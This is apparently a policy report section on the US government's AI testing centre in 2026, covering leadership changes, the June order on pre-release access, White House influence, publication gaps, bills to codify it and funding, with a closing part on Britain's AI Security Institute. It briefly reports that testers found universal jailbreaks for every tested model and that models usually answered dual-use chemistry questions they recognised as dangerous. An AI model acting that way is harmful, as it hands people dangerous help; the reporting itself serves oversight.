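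The centre's freedom to publish had probably shrunk, though the evidence is indirect. In the last two months of 2024 the institute put its name to two reports on American models. In the second half of 2025 it published full reports only on Chinese models, while American companies released its findings about their own products. No public evidence shows that an official blocked a report, and confidentiality agreements or a shortage of staff could explain the pattern. Still, customers in 2025 could read the centre's findings, in some detail, on how easily a jailbreak defeated DeepSeek's model, but had to rely on OpenAI for such information about ChatGPT.

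## The United States in 2026: lost directors, a third name and a pull towards the White House

The US centre entered 2026 without a permanent director. When NIST briefed its advisory committee on AI in March, Andrew Kane, the centre's chief of staff, introduced the centre's work (NIST, 2026). The centre's five focus areas were the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign conditions that favour American AI, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. The list did not include testing for dangerous abilities, although the staff were still doing it. In April, for example, they evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

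The table gives the main events of the year and what each account rests on.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns becomes director and leaves within days | Press reports |
| April | Chris Fall succeeds him | Commerce Department |
| May | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements | Public announcement |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on voluntary access to models before release | Published text |
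| 20 July | Fall's resignation becomes public, and NIST's director becomes acting head | Commerce Department spokesperson |
| August | Members of Congress ask why the centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems | Press report |
| 29 September | Trump orders agencies to write "super intelligence" | Published text |
| 4 October | Trump names the leaders of a Super Intelligence Force | Presidential announcement |
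| 12 October | News that three of the centre's senior officials will move to the White House | Unnamed officials |
| October | The centre and two security agencies issue guidance on AI incidents | Published text |
| 8 November | News that the centre's staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |
| 23 November | Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, becomes acting National Cyber Director | Unnamed White House official |

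### Two directors in four months

ABC News says the government fired Burns, while MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. MeriTalk quotes nobody in government on the reason, so that explanation depends on the Post's reporting. It is plausible because the administration had been hostile to the company since the previous autumn.

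The objection to Burns could have been reasonable, since he would have had a conflict of interest in overseeing tests of models from his former employer and its competitors. But governments usually deal with such conflicts by keeping the official out of the cases concerned, and the department presumably knew where he had worked before it hired him.

Fall took over about a week after the Post's report. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, and then advised the deputy commerce secretary. That made him a politically safer choice than someone from an AI company, but he resigned after three months.

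According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), an unnamed department official said afterwards that everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary. The department had just lost its second director since April, so it had a reason to say this, but the claim has some support. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had reportedly spent the previous weeks assessing candidates for the permanent job. Raman became acting head, and officials expected to name a successor "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later, ABC News reported that the post was still empty.

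From Elizabeth Kelly's exit in February 2025 to November 2026, the centre apparently had its own director for little more than three months. An acting head who also runs all of NIST has less time to recruit testers or negotiate with developers, and is in a weaker position to refuse a request from the White House.

### The June order on access to models

Meanwhile the government needed more testing. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos model had proved able to carry out cyber attacks, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, helped lead the government's response. Trump was due to sign an order on the subject on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

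Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June. The text, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a process that works roughly like this:

1. The agencies build classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyber attacks, and decide how capable it must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
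2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count. The director of the NSA decides.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

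All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release.

The earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR also notes that the draft called for consultation with the director of NIST, whereas the signed order calls for consultation with the Commerce Secretary "through" the director. The Secretary already had authority over NIST, so the change is small, but it puts a politician ahead of the head of a scientific agency.

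The order does not mention the US centre. NIST is to be consulted on the design of the process, but neither it nor the Commerce Department is among those the NSA director should consult when deciding whether a model is covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before release. That overlooks the centre's testing agreements with five developers, as Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) pointed out.

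There is a good reason to give the NSA this job, since its staff can compare a model's attacks with classified knowledge of real attacks, which the centre's unclassified tests cannot do. Biden's 2024 memorandum had also divided the work, leaving nuclear risks to the Energy Department. But cybersecurity was one of the centre's main subjects, and the order gave developers a second place to take their models. A company short of staff time might prefer the programme whose decisions affect who gets its model first.

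The order also created a clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs before attackers can use AI to exploit them. The Treasury leads it, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The centre was reportedly left out, which matches the order's text. This probably matters less than its omission from the testing process, because the centre measures models and does not repair software.

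In the same month, the government took export-control action against Anthropic's models. Officials have to know what a model can do to justify restricting its export, and the Commerce Department, which administers most export controls on commercial technology, had its own unit for testing models. In July the administration was also considering sanctions against Chinese companies accused of distilling American models, or training a model on another model's answers. Either policy could give the centre more work, but its appropriation was still up to $10 million.

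### A third name

Trump began promoting the term "super intelligence" at the United Nations on 22 September, arguing that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". A week later he signed the order that made the term official. The order defines super intelligence as the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Researchers often use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, so the centre's new name wrongly suggests that it deals only with such systems.

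The order does not change existing regulations, contracts or grants. Officials "will not acknowledge" the old terms where the new ones apply, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The newspaper linked the change to AI's growing unpopularity and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on the technology.

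The renaming was part of a wider change and was not aimed at the centre. The NSA's AI security centre and NIST's AI consortium also changed names, and The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI office followed on 13 November, promising that its programmes would continue uninterrupted. The centre's new name did more than replace "AI" with "SI", which would have made it the Center for SI Standards and Innovation. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which puts innovation ahead of standards.

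The centre's task list on NIST's website in late November was essentially Lutnick's list of June 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI". The third name therefore matters less than the second, when the centre gained new tasks and lost old ones.

It could still cause practical trouble. Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and to say whether existing laws should change to match. Any bill to write the centre into law would have to choose between the two vocabularies, and a later president could reverse the order without Congress.

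### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force a few days after the terminology order, following a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. Lutnick, whose department houses the centre, is not among them. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, the Force has no statutory authority of its own, though it can coordinate agencies that have legal powers.

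Trump had also asked the companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. The administration has not said who will check that they do, although the centre would be an obvious candidate because it has testing agreements.

On 12 October, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. The report cited a White House official and did not name the three. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

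Commerce and White House officials explained the arrangement differently. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around April, when Burns left. A White House official said that problems coordinating with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer. Both accounts can be true, but each favours the speaker's own side. If the Commerce account is right, the White House was already helping to run the centre while Fall was director.

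The Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November, citing two former officials, described a looser arrangement of informal reporting to a White House office. The two reports agree on the direction of the change but not on its details, and they leave it unclear whether anyone has physically moved or who now approves the centre's work. Nothing has changed on paper, since NIST still lists the centre as its own.

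On 19 November the administration announced that Cairncross, one of the arrangement's two supervisors, was leaving. He had clashed at times with colleagues and technology executives over how to increase oversight of leading models, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. His chosen successor, Kirsten Davies, is awaiting Senate confirmation, and Clayton is doing the job in the meantime, as MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reported on 23 November. If the reported plan still stands, the centre's senior staff now answer partly to the country's intelligence chief.

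### Which publications stopped

The claim that the centre has stopped publishing is true of some kinds of work and false of others.

| Kind of output | Latest example | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese models | GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model released in June 2026 | The centre |
| Full reports on American models | OpenAI's o1, late 2024 | The institute, with its British counterpart |
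| Joint exercises with the UK institute | One in mid-2026 | Both institutes |
| Guidance for developers | Ten practices for AI incidents, October 2026 | The centre, the NSA and CISA |
| Tests made with companies | DualChem, October 2026 | Scale AI |

The centre seems to have stopped publishing reports that assess a particular model. In late November the newest one on its page was still the assessment of GLM-5.2, which carries the centre's previous name and so dates from before the autumn. A quiet autumn would not be surprising by itself, because the centre published at least four assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and the summer of 2026, or one every three or four months. Members of Congress were already asking in August why the reports had suddenly stopped, which is better evidence. They may have known of finished work that the centre had not published.

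The gap in publications on American models goes back to the end of 2024, so even before the summer the centre had published little to help customers choose between them.

The October guidance shows that the centre could still publish in its own name. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance covers five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. For example, a developer should confirm that it has contained an agent before letting it resume work. A task group in NIST's consortium commented on the draft. But the guidance followed a workshop that NIST held in May, when Fall was still director, so staff may have been finishing work already under way.

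Work on DualChem also began earlier, under the 2025 partnership with Scale AI. The benchmark tests how models handle chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale ran it on about 30 advanced models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best scored about 67%, FedScoop reported. Even when a model recognised that a question could be dangerous, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

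These findings on how safely AI systems perform are just what Congress was asking for, but a company published them. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said it was up to the government to analyse the results and make policy. The centre has not published any such analysis.

Political interference could explain the halt, since assessments name companies and guidance does not. A shortage of technical testers would produce the same pattern, and ABC News reports that the centre has lost staff. Secrecy could also explain it. Under the June order, the results of cyber tests are classified and the agencies share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so work that the centre might once have published may now feed into a secret process. Public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

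### Independence or influence

Critics of the White House's role want experts without party loyalties to do this work. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Lutnick already controlled the centre, so the report overstates the independence it could lose by calling it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. Custom and NIST's reputation for leaving measurements to scientists had protected it.

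That protection still mattered. The White House sets AI policy and hears directly from the companies, as the postponed signing in May showed. A tester who found a serious flaw in a leading company's model would be reporting it to people the company's chief executive can phone. Staff who expect trouble may also choose safer subjects, so officials may never need to suppress a finding.

The case for closer ties to the White House is stronger than critics allow. The June order gave Commerce no say in which models the NSA covers, but it told the NSA director to consult the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, the posts that Cairncross and Kratsios held. Staff who report to those two officials can get their results considered in that decision even though the order excluded their own department from it, which is a real gain for a unit that other agencies were starting to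 bypass.

The plan's weakness is that it depends on particular people. Cairncross lost his job within six weeks of the first report of the plan. A White House official's list of the offices Clayton works with on AI and cybersecurity included the NSA, the Treasury and the Pentagon but not Commerce or NIST.

Closer ties may not bring more money either. The centre's $10 million is about an eighth of what Britain spends on its institute each year, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. The president can request more, but Congress decides. From January the Democrats will control both chambers, and some of them have accused the administration of being too deferential to technology companies. They may want to pay for more testing, but they have less reason to do so if the testers answer to Trump's staff.

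## The attempts to write the US centre into law

The White House could take more control of the centre in 2026 because no act of Congress set the centre's place in government or its duties. Members of both parties had been trying to pass such an act since 2024.

### The bills of 2024

Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024 with another Democrat, John Hickenlooper, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn. Her committee approved it by voice vote at the end of July. In September the House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which also had sponsors from both parties. That bill would have renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, which suggests that its sponsors already saw the word "safety" as a liability.

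Republican support in the Senate committee came with an amendment from Ted Cruz that would have stopped federal agencies from recommending that developers design AI to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Democrats who wanted to save the institute would have had to accept the amendment or reopen the argument on the Senate floor.

In October more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits sent Congress a letter asking it to write the institute into law before the end of the year. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation organised the letter with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. The signatories mainly argued that other countries were setting up institutes and would shape AI standards if America did not.

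Neither bill reached the floor. House Republican leaders controlled that chamber's timetable and had shown little interest in passing AI laws. In the Senate, a minor bill usually passes quickly only if nobody objects, and Cruz was likely to object. The remaining route was the annual defence authorisation bill, to which members attach unrelated measures because it passes every year. It passed in December 2024 without authorising the institute. By then Trump had won the election, and Republicans who liked the institute had reason to wait and reshape it under their own president. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

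### Which names mean the same text

In January 2026, Obernolte announced a new attempt that built on the recommendations of a bipartisan House task force he had helped lead, MeriTalk reported. Several names have circulated since then, and some refer to the same text.

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act, the "Obernolte–Trahan framework", on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A discussion draft is released for comment, and the House cannot vote on it. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees, so the sponsors split it up, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The provisions codifying the centre went into the AI Security and Innovation Act, and the rules for developers went into the FRONTIER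 Act.

| Name | Date in 2026 | Main contents | Pre-emption of state AI laws | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | 4 June | Codifies the centre at $100 million a year for 2027–2029; audits and reporting for large developers; much else | Yes, for three years | Never introduced whole |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | 18 June | Codifies the centre at $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | No | Through the House Science Committee |
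| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July | Audits, incident reports and risk plans for the most advanced models | Yes | With the House Energy and Commerce Committee |

Saxena reported that eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. The committee's record lists ten, all from its 25 June meeting, so the eleventh is probably the FRONTIER Act. Some of the ten were older than the draft, which had incorporated them.

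Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire private auditors every six months, and the centre would certify the auditors, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). H.R. 9363, by contrast, gives the centre's director no regulatory or enforcement power. The draft's version of the centre might last longer, because an audit system that companies rely on is harder to close than a laboratory whose tests are optional, but the draft is also much harder to pass than H.R. 9363.

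### A unanimous vote

The Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to none. Obernolte's first co-sponsor was Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also co-sponsored the bill (U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026)).

Members from both parties used the meeting to add work that the administration had not asked for, though all three substantive amendments that the committee adopted came from Democrats. Bill Foster's amendment covers standards for AI agents, and Foushee's adds research on explaining how models reach their answers. George Whitesides's would have the centre assess trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves, a subject close to the loss of control that governments had discussed at Bletchley. No Republican forced a recorded vote on any of them.

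Funding was harder to agree on. Obernolte's June draft would have authorised $100 million a year, or $300 million over three years. His bill two weeks later cut this to $20 million a year, or $120 million over six years. He then offered and withdrew an amendment to restore the $100 million a year. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said that perhaps even the proposed increase was too small, but that the committee should not "undermine future progress on the bill". He seems to have feared that a larger sum would lose votes on the floor.

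The vote was unanimous partly because Foushee withdrew an amendment on child safety assessments and Obernolte withdrew his attempt to lift the cap on expert hires. Roll Call reported that the Democrat Luz Rivas said the majority had threatened to pull another bill considered that morning if she offered her amendment on the local effects of data centres. The 29 votes are good evidence that members agreed on having a centre, but weaker evidence that they agreed on what it should cost or study, because the committee put off those arguments.

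### What the bill would protect

The terms below come from the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that the committee then amended.

| Aspect of durability | What the bill would secure | What opponents could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A centre inside NIST, which a Commerce Secretary could not close by decision | Let the law expire after five years |
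| Tasks | A duty to evaluate both American models and those of foreign adversaries | Define the models that count very narrowly |
| Resources | Permission to spend $20 million a year, and special pay for up to 15 experts | Provide less money, or none, and leave posts empty |
| Freedom to publish | Review of publications under NIST's normal procedures, where the director finds this practicable | Publish nothing, because publication is optional |

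The bill would make the centre more secure, because anyone who sued over a shutdown would have a statute to rely on. It would also define the centre's tasks more firmly. Since 2024 the centre has published full reports only on Chinese models, and the bill would at least require it to test American ones.

One clause would give the centre's director a right to take part in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. It would have mattered in June 2026, when Trump's order on access to models left the centre out of such a process.

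Under the bill, the centre would also need a developer's consent to publish information the developer gave it, and no federal or state regulator could use that information against the developer. These protections should help the centre get access to models. But the consent rule would let a company block the publication of awkward details, and a director who wanted to stay silent could cite it.

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director without Senate confirmation. The director would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so an administration could remove a future director the same way it removed Collin Burns. The Secretary would have three months after the bill became law to fill the post, but would face no penalty for leaving it empty.

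If this bill were law, a new president who disliked the centre could still weaken it without obviously breaking the law. The Secretary could appoint a loyal director, who would help write the definition of a "covered" AI system in coordination with the president's science adviser, the Director of National Intelligence and the cybersecurity agency. If they limited the definition to models that can design a nuclear weapon, most of the centre's testing duties would shrink too. Five staff could then do the remaining work, send Congress the annual report the bill requires, and publish nothing else.

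An appropriations committee could do as much damage with less effort. It could leave the centre out of its spending bill, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment, or forbid the centre to spend money on a particular subject.

The bill also has some drafting problems. If Congress passed it in December 2026, it would authorise money through fiscal 2032 but expire in December 2031, in the first quarter of that fiscal year. It would require the Secretary to establish a centre, but it does not transfer the present centre's staff or testing agreements to the new one. The centre's statutory name would be the Center for AI Security and Innovation, while the amended table of contents still has "Standards" in place of "Security". The main section keeps the heading "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", which is left over from 2024. Most of these problems would be easy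 to fix, but nobody has needed to fix them because the bill has not been close to a final vote.

### Pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The June draft would stop states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use those models. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois.

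The argument for overriding state rules on AI training is better than its critics usually admit. A developer trains a model once for the whole country, so if all fifty states set their own rules on training, the strictest state could end up governing everyone. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, complained of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) noted that critics think safety rules matter most while a model is being built. Congress would also be replacing laws that states have already passed with a federal system that does not yet exist.

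Under the draft, a large developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faced imminent death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline only if the federal rule sets a minimum that states can exceed.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped organise the 2024 letter for the institute, opposed the draft that would have codified it. Its president, Brad Carson, called the pre-emption a "generational mistake", and the group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but still opposed it. The AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, also opposed it, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Cybersecurity Dive reported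 that some Republicans had the opposite objection, that the draft's rules for developers could hold back innovation.

Hardly any of these objections concerned the centre. Including it helped the package's sponsors but hurt the centre's chances of becoming law, because the rest of the package was controversial. Splitting the draft solved this problem, because H.R. 9363 contains no pre-emption and could pass alone. But in September Obernolte told an industry conference that the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December, which would bring the problem back.

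Congress had already rejected pre-emption of state AI laws twice, in a 99–1 Senate vote in July 2025 and by leaving it out of the defence bill for fiscal 2026. Republicans who want pre-emption have few popular measures to attach it to, and writing the centre into law is one of them.

### The position in December 2026

None of the committee's bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, when 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. After the midterms the sponsors had until 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets and every unpassed bill lapses. Obernolte said that Republicans hoped to pass the summer's legislation before then, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The article gives the centre's funding as $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, which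 matches the June draft, so Republicans were probably hoping to pass the combined package.

Trahan has less reason to hurry, because her party will control the House in January and she can probably get a bill closer to her own views by waiting. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Waiting is a sensible way to bargain over pre-emption, but it leaves the centre without a statute for longer.

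The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus may help. Whitesides, who added the amendment on AI research to H.R. 9363, leads it with the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran. It had more than two dozen members at its launch. The caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails. But a caucus is a voluntary group of members that has no budget and cannot send a bill to the floor.

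The annual defence bill is the other possible route. The 2020 act that H.R. 9363 would amend became law as part of one. For fiscal 2027, however, the AI provisions members were pressing hardest to attach were restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. Both Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding them, while the centre had no comparable campaign behind it.

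### Money for fiscal 2027

The fiscal year began on 1 October without a regular spending bill. A stopgap law keeps most programmes at about their 2026 funding level until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). In early December negotiators were discussing another stopgap, to last until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). If they agree, the centre will spend at least half the year at about its 2026 funding level.

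That money has little legal backing. The "up to $10,000,000" appears in the explanatory statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. Such statements do not usually have the force of law, though agencies normally follow them. The same statement sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole, whereas the centre's $10 million is a maximum.

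The outlook for NIST is worse. *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) gives the agency's current budget as $1.85 billion, the president's request for 2027 as $854 million and the House subcommittee's figure as $1.3 billion. These totals include earmarks, which are grants for projects that individual members of Congress choose. Without earmarks, the House subcommittee would cut the budget by about 14%, from $1.19 billion to $1.03 billion, and the president would cut it by about 28%. Either cut would leave NIST, the centre's parent agency, with little money to add to the centre's budget.

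The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill containing these cuts by 32 votes to 28, six weeks before the Science Committee's 29–0 vote (AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026)). The 32–28 vote covered several departments and was not a judgement on the centre, but the centre's money has to come through such bills.

### Protection or agreement in committee

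The centre seems to have support in both parties. Committees approved codifying it in 2024 and again in 2026 with no recorded vote against, and a Republican Congress gave it $10 million when the president wanted to shrink NIST. That support may have discouraged Lutnick from closing the centre in 2025, when abolishing it would have been easy. Nobody outside the department can know whether it did, but he kept a body that Obernolte and several Republican senators had backed.

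The centre's supporters have not protected much else. They did not prevent the loss of two directors in four months, the centre's exclusion from the June order or the halt in its reports on models, which continued after members of Congress had asked about it. The centre still lacks a statute partly because party leaders have never given its bill time, not only because Congress is slow. On 1 December the House passed a large and contested bill on energy permits by 249 votes to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour, because party leaders had given it time.

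Support for testing models is also broader than support for this centre. On 10 November the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, a separate measure despite its similar name. It would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release for a 30-day review, which the agency could extend by 30 days, MeriTalk reported. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but the NSA would do the reviews. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, wants NIST to lead a testing process, while Bernie Sanders and the House Democrat Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring.

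So far, support from both parties has helped to keep the centre open and given it a small budget, but it has not extended to anything that would require party leaders to give up time or money. The Democrats who take over in January can change that more easily than the outgoing majority, because they will set the timetable in both chambers. They will also have to decide whether the NIST centre is still the body they want to protect, and any bill they pass will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

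## The United Kingdom: one institute under three prime ministers

Like the US centre, the British institute has no statute, but it has fared better. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023. Keir Starmer became prime minister in July 2024 after Labour won a general election, and Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced him in July 2026. Both Labour governments kept the institute and gave it more money, and the most serious interruption to its work came from the US government.

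### Sunak's institute and Labour's promise

In April 2023 Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, answered peers' questions that September at a hearing recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). In November Sunak turned the taskforce into the institute.

Sunak preferred testing AI models to regulating them. He argued that Britain should not rush to regulate and that a government had to understand the models before it could write sensible laws about them. The institute would provide that understanding, using whatever access developers chose to give it.

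Labour fought the 2024 election on a different policy. Its manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). This policy gave the new government no reason to close the institute its opponents had founded, because regulating AI models requires people who can test them.

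Peter Kyle, Starmer's first technology secretary, went further that November. He told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within a year to make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. The government did neither. It kept the voluntary agreements and left the institute inside a ministry, and the main change it made was to the institute's name.

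### The renaming of February 2025

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. According to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, from his ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), "security" reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

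The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. A few weeks after DeepSeek's free model caused alarm, Kyle wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

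Kyle excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's scope. In his letter, he assigned bias to the department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and to its programme on AI assurance, which means checking that a system is safe and does what its makers claim.

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle defended the exclusion by saying that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and did not decide what counted as discrimination. This is a good argument for a small unit without a statute to make. Republicans had attacked NIST for making such judgements, and an institute that avoids them gives a future government one less reason to close it.

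The case against excluding bias is that developers give the institute models that nobody else in British government can examine before release, and neither of Kyle's alternatives came with that access. Its staff can measure whether a model marks down job applicants from one ethnic group, even if ministers then have to decide what to do about it. The announcement was also inconsistent, because it justified leaving out bias by the need to study "the most serious risks" but added fraud, which is common and rarely catastrophic.

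DSIT quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". He was largely right about the testing of dangerous abilities, but the institute gained a new team and excluded two subjects. Loss of control remained one of its subjects. Kyle said in Munich that the staff wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and his letter warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In *AI Security Institute*, a minister's answer in the House of Lords that October, Lloyd (2025) included autonomous systems among the institute's subjects. British ministers named this risk openly while American officials avoided the vocabulary of AI safety.

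The timing made it look as if Britain was following Vance, though it was not copying the American renaming, which came almost four months later. Bias and free speech were the subjects Republicans complained about most, so a government that wanted its institute to keep working with American companies and officials had a reason to drop them. The British government also wanted American investment, and on the day it renamed the institute it announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, on using AI to help the economy grow. There is no public evidence that Washington asked for the new name.

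### What the institute published under Starmer

In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the results. AI models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. The institute's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safety rules in general, for one generation of models and several hours for the next.

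Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. DSIT reported this in the same sentence as a claim of "huge strides" in safeguards, a way for ministers to make a result sound better without changing it.

The institute's best-known work under Starmer was its test of Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed governments in April 2026. The Star reported that no other government body outside the United States received the model for safety testing, and that the institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Ministers quickly used the findings in an open letter telling business leaders that the institute believed the capabilities of advanced models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before.

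The letter overstated what the institute had measured. The eight-month figure in the *Trends Report* applied to the length of some cyber tasks that a model could complete without human direction, not to ability in general. A later account, IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, put the figure at just under five months by February. Even so, the episode shows why a government would want to keep the institute, because it gave ministers a specific warning within a week of the announcement.

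### Burnham, a Cabinet seat and an uncertain host

When Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, the governing party stayed the same. A change of leader alone can also put a British agency at risk, but Burnham kept Starmer's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and gave him a seat at the Cabinet table. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, Burnham told the Commons in September that this had raised the level of discussion about AI in government, and he invited other parties to take part.

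It is less clear which department now hosts the institute. Narayan's post covers both the new business and science department and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The Cabinet Office answered journalists' questions about the institute in September and announced changes to its leadership, but the government does not seem to have published notice of a formal transfer from DSIT.

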